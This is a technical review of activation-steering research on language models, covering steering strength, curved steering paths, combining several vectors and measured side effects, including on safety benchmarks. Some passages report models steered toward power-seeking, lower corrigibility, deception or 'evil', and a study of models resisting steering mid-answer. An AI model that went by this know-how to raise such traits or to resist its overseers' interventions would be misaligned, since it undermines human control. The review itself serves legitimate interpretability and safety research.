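The 1-point limit is stricter than it sounds, because the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy has to stay within it. Suppose steering turns 2.5% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the interval still reaches about a point below zero, so some failures at this limit may be due to noise.

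No single strength suits every case. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for their simplified model that the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies by prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that the best strength also depends on the model and the method. With one method, higher strengths sharply lowered general answer quality in two models, whereas contrastive activation addition often improved with more strength.

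### Days of the week on a circle

Even a moderate step can produce an activation that the model would never produce naturally. A model's natural activations occupy only a small region of the activation space, called the activation manifold. If this region is curved, a straight line between two of its points can pass outside it. In the best-known example, Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

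Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a vector leads straight from Monday to Thursday. Halfway there, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and at most 1.22 from the other days, so it is not clearly close to any day. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, it would be 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.25 from the next nearest days.

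At full strength, the straight vector from Monday reaches Thursday. Adding it again leads to a point almost three times as far from the centre as any day of the week, rather than to Sunday, because no fixed difference can represent a cycle.

### Following the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with paths that follow the curve. They fitted the curve in three steps:

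1. Ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the activations at layer 28.
2. Keep the 64 directions in which the activations vary most, and average all activations that share a correct answer. This gives one point per day.
3. Draw a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the seven points.

A second curve, fitted to the model's output probabilities, also forms a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and most of the rest to the days on either side.

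To steer the model from one day to another, the researchers replaced its activation with points on a path between the two days' average activations. The straight path mixes the two averages in changing proportions, and the curved path follows the spline. They tried 50 points on each path and averaged the results over 16 prompts. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of these straight paths, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

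They repeated the test with months, letters and ages. The table shows the outputs' distance from the curve of natural outputs, summed along the path.

| Task | Shape | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Loop | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | Loop | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | Open curve | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | Open curve | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The researchers also worked backwards from a series of natural outputs, searching for activations that would produce them. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, though the match for ages was only moderate. This is better evidence than the table alone that the curve affects behaviour, because the search didn't require the activations to stay on the curve.

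The straight and curved paths start and end at the same points, so they differ only in between. If the goal is to make the model answer "Thursday", a full step along the straight path works just as well. The intermediate points matter for traits that come in degrees, such as formality, because one may want to go only part of the way. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model from predictions centred on 300 towards predictions centred on 700. When straight steering had moved the centre to 500, the predictions were spread much more widely than they should have been. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original size.

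### When a curve is worth fitting

A straight step of a given length ends farther from a surface that bends more sharply. A step of length 1 along the tangent of a sphere with a radius of 100 ends 0.005 above the surface. On a sphere with a radius of 0.5, the same step ends 0.62 above it, which is more than the radius.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved steering on artificial activations. They placed two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ in a 512-dimensional space, and varied the curvature setting κ from 0.1 to 20. They then steered from one group towards the other at strengths from 0 to 20. Below a κ of 2, the two methods did about equally well. Above roughly 8, straight steering pushed the points far off the surface, and above 10, curved steering stayed about three times closer to it. Curved steering got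 at least as close to the target group as straight steering in 72.9% of the settings tested.

The method computes new coordinates for each activation that include products of the original ones, so a straight step in the new coordinates is a curved step in the old ones. The result can be converted back into an activation only approximately, so the method adds back whatever part of the original the new coordinates missed. The results were mixed in two small language models. In the table, the figures for the first two targets are the rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the figures for the other two are the rise in a judge's score out of 100.

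| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

Across both models, the curved method did better than straight steering on seven of the eight targets in multiple-choice questions. In written answers, it did better on three, worse on four and the same on one. Straight steering hardly changed any multiple-choice behaviour in Phi-3.5-mini, which may mean that the vector or its strength was poorly chosen, so the jump from 2.1 to 93.4 probably exaggerates the benefit of curvature.

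The curved methods also need more data, computation or prior knowledge. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per behaviour, compared with 200 to 300 examples in the original datasets, and their method must convert every activation into the new coordinates and back as the model generates text. Wurgaft and colleagues needed to know in advance that Tuesday follows Monday. Nobody has a similar ordering for kinds of flattery or refusal, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested such concepts, or any output longer than a single token. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove the need for labels by learning the curve from the activations.

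For most traits, a straight vector at modest strength is the sensible first choice. Steering along a curve is worth the effort when the concept has a known order or forms a cycle, or when straight steering works at full strength but fails at intermediate strengths.

### A cylinder around each prompt

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* proposes an explanation other than curvature for why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. It still treats concepts as straight directions, but lets them overlap and describes their effect separately for each prompt. The axis of the cylinder is the ideal step from a prompt's activation to one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the concept. A real steering vector also has a part at right angles to this axis. According to the hypothesis, that part helps the concept when it points in some directions,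 called sensitive sectors, and hinders it in others.

Suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0) and two steering vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the axis. If the behaviour score has the gradient (0.2, 0.6, 0) at this prompt, the first vector raises it by 1.0 per unit of strength and the second lowers it by 0.2.

In tests on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, shrinking the part of the vector at right angles to the axis made the concept appear only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent as the strength increased further. For a single prompt, the favourable and unfavourable angles of rotation around the axis remained much the same at different distances along it.

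This pattern can arise without overlapping concepts. The gradient at a prompt will usually have some component perpendicular to the axis, and with any such component, moving toward one side raises the score and moving toward the opposite side lowers it. The cylinder may therefore be another way to describe the familiar problem that the gradient changes from prompt to prompt.

Under the hypothesis, if there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, so we can't predict which sectors are sensitive from the axis alone. Consistent with this, prompts with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (r = −0.034). But this only rules out predictions from difference vectors. Computing the gradient at the prompt, or trying a small strength first, gives information that the axis doesn't contain.

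### Recovery in mid-answer

Sometimes a steered model starts to go off topic and then corrects itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated direction from a sparse autoencoder at every token. They set the strength for each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored every attempt.

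Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, recovered in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers included a restart. In one case, a direction for body positions made Llama 3.3 70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a second explanation, which scored 75 but strayed into a law of optics.

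Recovery was most common slightly below the researchers' standard steering strength. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised its share of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Reading off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, even with no added vector to detect. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% when steering continued on the same source prompts. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. The vector therefore makes restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

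The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still being applied. The steered model scored 8.7 for staying on topic when it had no earlier text to continue, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after its own corrections. On-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal process that counteracts the vector, or the model's statement that it made a mistake could simply be a stronger cue than ordinary text.

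Fewer than 4% of the answers included a successful restart, so these recoveries are too rare to make steering useless. But the count leaves out cases where the model drifts back to the topic without an explicit restart. The researchers also chose concrete, irrelevant directions because these make a departure from the topic easy to see. A vector for caution or flattery leaves the answer on topic, so it may give the model much less to correct.

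### Will larger models stop responding?

A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the range of usable steering strengths will shrink as models improve. The steering must be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that the model keeps its abilities. Once the minimum strength exceeds the maximum, no strength works.

One experiment tested whether steering could make Gemma 3 models of several sizes say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk", and five short Python problems measured how much ability the models lost. The range of steering strengths that worked was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two further questions, about a capital city and a planet.

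The vector in the owl test was made from "owl" and "hawk", so it raises one wrong answer relative to another, but to change the model's answer it has to raise "owl" relative to "falcon". The other two questions avoid this problem because their vectors used the right answer. All three try to override a fact that the model knows, and the author suspects that larger models store such facts more redundantly. That would make facts harder to change, but it would be weak evidence about tendencies such as tone or caution, which Bas and Novak found easier to steer than knowledge.

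Other evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that contrastive activation addition becomes less effective in larger Llama 2 models, and the recoveries in their own experiments were concentrated in the largest model they tested. But Gemma 2 27B hardly ever recovered, and because they tested only one 70-billion-parameter model, they can't separate the effect of size from that of training. The dose-response formula worked as well in Llama 3.1 70B as in the 8-billion-parameter version, and the trained vectors in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tended to work better in larger models.

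In the comments on the post, one researcher reports no clear decline in Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters with a different method, which derives its directions from the model's weights. The author replies to such suggestions that steering would then depend on people continually finding better methods. This worry is reasonable for anyone who plans to rely on one fixed vector, and it is a reason to measure the usable range again for every new model. The existing tests don't support the stronger prediction that the range will soon disappear for every trait and method.

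## Can several concepts be added at once?

People often want a model to have more than one quality, such as being both brief and expert. The simplest approach is to make a steering vector for each quality and add them all. Single vectors already vary in reliability, and one that works alone may not work when others are present.

### What additivity requires

Let v and w be steering vectors for two concepts. Their effects on a behaviour score s are additive if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

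s(h + v + w) − s(h) = [s(h + v) − s(h)] + [s(h + w) − s(h)]

At first order this always holds, because (v + w)·∇s = v·∇s + w·∇s. At second order, with strengths α and β, there is an extra term that tests of either vector alone can't reveal:

αβ vᵀHw

Suppose that v alone raises the score by 1.0, w alone raises it by 0.5, and vᵀHw is −0.8. Together they raise it by 0.7 instead of 1.5. If there is no other curvature, halving both strengths gives a rise of 0.55 instead of 0.75, so the shortfall drops from 0.8 to 0.2.

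Whether the effects of two vectors appear to add also depends on the score, because equal steps in log-odds don't change the probability by equal amounts. If two vectors each add 2 to log-odds that start at −3, either one alone raises the probability by 22 percentage points, but both together raise it by 68. Logit differences are therefore the best score for testing additivity.

Effects can also add up correctly and still be unwanted. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make a model both warmer and less sycophantic, as one might want from an AI therapist. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer that matched each trait.

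| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both vectors added | 51.5% | 30.0% |

Adding the separate effects predicts 45.5% for sycophancy and 31.0% for warmth, close to the observed values. The combination failed because subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers warmth by 35 points, and adding the warmth vector restores only 4.5.

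### How much do the vectors overlap?

Two vectors overlap if they are not at right angles. If a and b both have length 1, their sum moves an activation along a by

(a + b)·a = 1 + cos(a, b)

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured such cosines for five tones of voice at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine between "concise" and "expert" was −0.45, so adding both gives each 0.55 times the push it would have alone. For "casual" and "empathetic" the cosine was 0.46, so each gets 1.46 times the push, which may be too much.

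Without rescaling, the longer vector dominates. If the expert vector were 2.8 times as long as the concise one, the push along "concise" would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, so adding both vectors would move the activation away from "concise". Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest of five personality vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 of the same model, but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14.

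These figures describe positions along the vectors, but behaviour depends on the gradient, which may point in a different direction. A small overlap between vectors therefore doesn't guarantee independent effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), no two of five steering vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait changed others. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that a steering vector could still produce a second behaviour, at rates of up to 80%, after that behaviour's direction was removed from the vector.

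Overlap isn't always harmful either. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly similar directions, but that the side effects of such overlaps are predictable and don't stop the vectors from being combined. They also added the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" at one layer, and both traits rose on a personality questionnaire. When they subtracted the compassion vector instead, the model stayed outgoing but became less agreeable. The rise in compassion is less impressive because the unsteered model had already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion in a separate test.

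### One layer or several?

One can add all the vectors at the same layer or add each at the layer where it works best. Using separate layers doesn't remove overlap. If we add v at layer 10 and w at layer 20, the residual stream carries v forward and v changes the outputs of the layers in between, so the activation at layer 20 already contains v and those changes when we add w.

In an early comparison, adding each concept's vector at a separate layer worked better than merging the vectors into one. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They merged the five vectors by summing or averaging them, with or without individual strengths, and then added or subtracted the result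 at layer 15. Only short-sightedness shifted substantially in the intended direction. For immigration, adding the merged vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it raised it, the reverse of the intended effect.

When the researchers added the vectors at layers 11 to 15, one per layer, those for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking worked about as well as they had alone. Those for agreeableness and opposition to immigration had weak, erratic effects. The sycophancy vector had hardly worked alone, so it could only add disturbance. The comparison also favoured separate layers, because the researchers tried many closely spaced overall strengths there but only a few fixed mixtures for the merged vector.

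Subbiah and colleagues didn't find the same advantage. They combined pairs of writing traits in four ways:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove the second vector's overlap with the first, then add both at full strength.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own best layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own best strength, then average them.
- **Unit norm:** rescale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength.

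If two traits had different best layers, the first and third methods also used separate layers. If the traits had the same best layer, the second method moved one vector down a layer. The table gives the average change in trait score compared with steering for one trait, and the coherence of the text, both out of 100.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, trait | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence | Llama 3.1 8B, trait | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence |
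|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits by at least 15 points, and using separate layers often produced incoherent text. In emails and summaries, the traits weakened further as the number of vectors rose from one to four. With four vectors, most methods failed to produce the requested traits or produced their opposites.

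Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, were more successful. They steered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to answer English questions briefly and in one of nine other languages. The language vector worked best in early layers and the conciseness vector in middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. The combination could produce short answers in the target language, but it usually scored lower than asking for them in the prompt, and results varied a lot between languages.

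The scoring may also be generous to very short answers. One of the successful examples is a German reply to a question about how vaccines work and what herd immunity is. It says that vaccines protect against infection, so there is no illness and no pain, but it leaves out herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the vectors combine because they are nearly at right angles. The language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly in late layers, especially for languages that need more tokens, and they think this may explain the uneven results. They call their evidence preliminary. The overlap appears in later layers than the ones where they added the vectors. They also measured brevity in tokens, so a language that needs more tokens may score worse even if its answers are just as short. They didn't test this pair with both vectors at one layer, so their results can't show how much using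 separate layers helped.

### Removing the overlap

Orthogonalisation makes steering vectors perpendicular before combining them. The simplest version, which Subbiah and colleagues used, subtracts from b its component along a:

b′ = b − (a·b)a

The sum a + b′ now gives a push of exactly 1 along a, whatever the overlap. The push along b is 1 + c − c², where c is the original cosine between a and b. For "casual" and "empathetic" that is 1.25, closer to 1 than before. For "concise" and "expert" it is 0.35, less than the 0.55 from plain addition. So when two concepts point in opposing directions, the method keeps the first at full strength but weakens the second more than plain addition does.

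Ogasawara and colleagues treat the concepts equally. They describe the part of an activation that lies in the plane of the two vectors as an amount of each, such as 2a + 0.5b, and set those amounts to chosen values instead of adding to them. Changing one amount doesn't affect the other, so the order of the changes doesn't matter. Everything outside the plane also stays the same.

To test this, the researchers measured how much one trait's average logit difference varied as they changed the steering strength for another trait. For pairs of vectors with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, the standard deviation fell from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 when they orthogonalised the vectors and set the amounts. But most of this gain seems to come from setting the amounts. When they set the traits one after the other without orthogonalising, the standard deviation was 0.98 for the first trait and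 0.36 for the second, an average of 0.67. Orthogonalisation mainly stops the second step from partly undoing the first.

In the therapist example, the full method raised warmth from 30.0% to 43.0%, still well below the 61.5% without steering. A version that adds to the amounts instead of setting them reached 42.0%. This version should be identical to plain addition according to the researchers' own formulas, so the strengths probably differed. In Qwen3 8B, a trait's steerable range grew from 0.54 to 0.69 when the second trait was turned down, but shrank from 0.62 to 0.38 when the second trait was turned up.

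*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that removing all overlap between personality vectors, by making them strictly perpendicular, substantially weakened steering. It suggests that the overlap keeps the vectors within the region where the model's activations naturally lie. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a less drastic way to reduce overlap, which is to train the vectors one after another. In that paper, plain addition made the text deteriorate before the model's personality changed much.

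### Rotating instead of adding

Adding several vectors can make an activation much longer. ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, instead turns the activation towards all the concepts at once:

1. For each concept, take the average difference between positive and negative examples, plus the main direction in which the individual differences vary around it.
2. Combine these directions into one shared subspace.
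3. At each token, check which concepts the activation points away from, and form a target direction that gives more weight to those it opposes most.
4. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace to face the target, without changing its length.

Suppose two concepts lie along perpendicular axes and the activation's component in their plane is (−3, −4). The target direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the method rotates the component to (3, 4), keeping its length at 5. Everything outside the plane is unchanged. If the activation already points towards every concept, the method does nothing.

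Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with plain addition on the five tones and on five personality traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. This is the average share of the targeted qualities that improved in Llama 3.2 3B:

| Concepts steered | Tones, added | Tones, ORBIT | Traits, added | Traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% | 42% | 81% |
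| 3 | 35% | 48% | 29% | 70% |

ORBIT helped much more with personality traits than with tones. In two of the three models tested, its average score for three tones was slightly lower than plain addition's. For "concise" and "expert", the pair with opposing vectors, the average score rose only from 6.63 to 7.03 out of 10. Rotating towards each concept separately and summing the changes gave 6.84, so the shared subspace contributed little for this pair.

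The methods also differ in ways other than rotation. ORBIT acts at every layer, whereas plain addition acted at one. After rotating, ORBIT can also add vectors at tokens whose activations point away from a concept, a "boost" that doesn't preserve the activation's length. For pairs of traits in Qwen2.5 7B, rotation alone scored 2.43, compared with about 1.7 without steering and at most 2.16 for plain addition. The boost raised the score to 3.51 and lowered coherence from 86.2 to 82.2. More than half of the improvement over no steering therefore came from adding vectors.

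### Why the studies disagree

Differences in steering strength explain part of the disagreement. Subbiah and colleagues had already tuned each vector close to the limit of coherent text, so adding two at full strength can easily push the model past that limit, even if the vectors don't overlap. Averaging instead weakens each vector, to half its strength when there are two and a quarter when there are four. This would explain why the unit-norm method produced more coherent text but weaker traits as the number of vectors grew.

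The number of concepts matters even when their vectors are perpendicular. The sum of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √n. If the total added vector must stay within a fixed length, four concepts added at equal strength can each have only half the strength that one could have alone.

The effects of overlap and layer are harder to separate. Language and brevity have nearly perpendicular vectors, and a text can easily be short in any language, so this pair was a favourable case. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same two tones can have similar directions in one layer and opposing directions in another. Kang and colleagues also placed their vectors at least eight layers apart, whereas those of Subbiah and colleagues were at most four apart. But van der Weij and colleagues had some success with adjacent layers, so distance between layers can't be the whole explanation. None of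 these studies varied one factor at a time among overlap, layer, strength and the number of concepts.

One can diagnose a particular pair of vectors by measuring logit differences with neither vector, each alone and both together, then repeating the measurements at half strength. If the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects shrinks to about a quarter, the cause is probably curvature, and weaker steering will help. If there is no gap but one vector alone already harms the other trait, as with warmth and sycophancy, weaker steering only scales down the conflict, and at least one of the vectors has to change.

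## What else changes when one concept is added?

Subtracting a sycophancy vector had the unintended side effect of making one model less warm. Ong and colleagues looked for side effects, meaning changes in any behaviour other than the steered one, by steering 67 behaviours one at a time and scoring all 67 each time. They did this in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

### The cross-effect matrix

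The behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include showing empathy, asking clarifying questions and making the smallest possible change to a program. The researchers built each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and collected the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They estimated each cell in four steps:

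1. Find the widest range of steering strengths at which the text doesn't degenerate.
2. Steer the model on 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, and generate four answers at each strength. The prompts include ambiguous requests, coding problems and angry complaints, because a behaviour such as empathy only shows when there is an occasion for it.
3. Have another language model, Gemma 4 31B, score every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
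4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the measured behaviour's score at different strengths. The cell is the average of the 96 slopes.

One steered behaviour needs 96 × 5 × 4 = 1,920 answers, so a full matrix takes about 128,000. A side effect in points is the slope multiplied by the width of the range. If a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength and the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the side effect is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points.

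Ong and colleagues kept only the vectors that changed their target behaviour as intended, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models. After correction for thousands of tests, between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative (volunteering suggestions that the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points.

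As a control, the researchers added random vectors at 7.5 times the usual strength, and scores moved by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects probably do not come from merely disturbing the activations. However, the control covered only six cells with one random seed, and a random direction overlaps little with any behaviour's gradient.

The matrix is fairly repeatable. Two halves of the prompts ordered the side effects similarly, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge model largely agreed with the first. The evidence from human ratings is weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and these ratings agreed with the judge's closely enough to meet the preset standard for only four behaviours.

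### From terse to elaborate

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Many vectors make answers more elaborate or more terse, which changes dozens of scores. In Gemma 3 4B, the initiative vector raised the score for giving examples by 0.91 points, and a vector for minimal answers lowered it by 0.92.

The pattern remained when Ong and colleagues statistically removed the effect of answer length on the scores, which suggests that it didn't arise just because the judge gave longer answers higher scores on many scales. In answers written without steering, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, so the scales don't normally move together this much.

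Checking whether answers have become longer or contain more examples is therefore an easy first test for side effects, but it would miss many of them. Roughly half of the significant effects barely changed when the researchers removed the main pattern from the matrix. In the two Gemma models, effects on safety behaviours lay mostly outside that pattern.

### When A raises B but B lowers A

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. The first-order approximation allows for this. Let vᵢ be the steering vector for behaviour i, and gᵢ the gradient of that behaviour's score. Then

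effect of steering i on behaviour j = vᵢ·gⱼ

effect of steering j on behaviour i = vⱼ·gᵢ

The products g₂ · v₁ and g₁ · v₂ contain different vectors, so they can differ in size and even in sign. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), g₁ = (1, −1) and g₂ = (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own score, by 1 and 1.1 per unit of strength. But v₁ raises the second score by 0.5, while v₂ lowers the first by 0.2. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0.6 in either order, so it can't capture this difference.

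Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Most of these opposite-sign pairs also passed a stricter test of both effects together: 39 of 39 in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma 3 12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5 7B.

This is a problem for the common practice of using the cosine between two steering vectors to predict whether one will affect the other's behaviour. Cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best adjusted version at most 23%. The best version differed between models, and finding it requires measuring the side effects first. Changing the inner product doesn't remove the problem if its matrix M is symmetric, as in the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, because vᵢᵀMvⱼ is still the same in both orders.

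Asymmetry can't be the main reason cosine does so badly, though. A symmetric measure has to get one sign wrong in every pair with opposite signs, but it could still get 87 to 91% of the signs right across all mutually coupled pairs. A larger problem is that some behaviours change easily under almost any vector while others hardly change at all, and the cosine between two vectors contains no information about this. The measured behaviour alone accounts for 34 to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, and the steered behaviour for only 5 to 15%.

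### Forecasting from unsteered text

To forecast a side effect without steering, one needs an estimate of the gradient gⱼ. Ong and colleagues get one from ordinary answers. They train a linear probe rⱼ to predict the score for behaviour j from activations four or five layers above the point of steering. They also fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the ones at the steering layer. The forecast is

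(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ = vᵢ·(Wᵀrⱼ)

so Wᵀrⱼ takes the place of the gradient. This needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

The table gives the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of held-out vectors. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
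| Cosine, adjusted for the spread of activations | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Forecast from W and the probes | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the measured side effects of the most similar vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The forecast beats both cosines, but someone who already has a measured matrix does better by copying from it.

For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine got the sign right in 66 to 75% of its own flagged cases, and on matched cases the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector. It is less useful for finding the largest effects, because listing the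 behaviours that moved most under other vectors found more of them.

Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Even when Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the probes to the true change in activations, the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.45. When they replaced the probes with vectors fitted to measured side effects, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Evidently, the best directions for recognising a behaviour in ordinary text differ from the best ones for predicting how steering will change it.

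### Side effects on safety tests

Most of the 67 behaviours concern how a model helps its users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used 17 datasets to test harmfulness, bias, hallucination (made-up or contradictory statements), social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the first three with five methods, and measured what they call entanglement:

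entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)² ]

The sum covers the n datasets outside the steered area. If four scores change by 10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is 7.1, although the average change is zero. Improvements count as much as losses, so the measure shows how much steering changed the scores, not how much harm it did.

Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning in every case. It was highest for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement, at above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. A team that tests a steered model only on reasoning problems would therefore see only the smallest side effects.

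The direction of a side effect can also differ between models. Vectors meant to stop a model from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B towards left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B towards right-leaning ones. Steering Qwen2.5 7B to give fewer stereotyped answers sometimes made it more likely to agree with openly prejudiced statements.

Siu and colleagues tested two precautions. The first rejects layers and settings that change the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. They measured this change by the KL divergence, which indicates how far one probability distribution lies from another:

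KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

If steering moves two equally likely tokens to probabilities of 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.087, just under the usual limit of 0.1. Dropping this check often more than doubled the entanglement.

The second precaution, conditional steering, applies the vector only when the activations resemble those from prompts that need steering. For harmfulness and hallucination, it kept most or all of the intended effect and caused less entanglement than steering without any check. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias look much like the ordinary prompts the researchers used to set the condition.

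### Costs in quality and ability

Stronger steering usually means larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The table shows how some of them changed the 2B model's answers, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Relevance, other languages |
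|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | +1.08 | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.47 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, every layer | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.58 |
| Average difference, one layer | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.61 |

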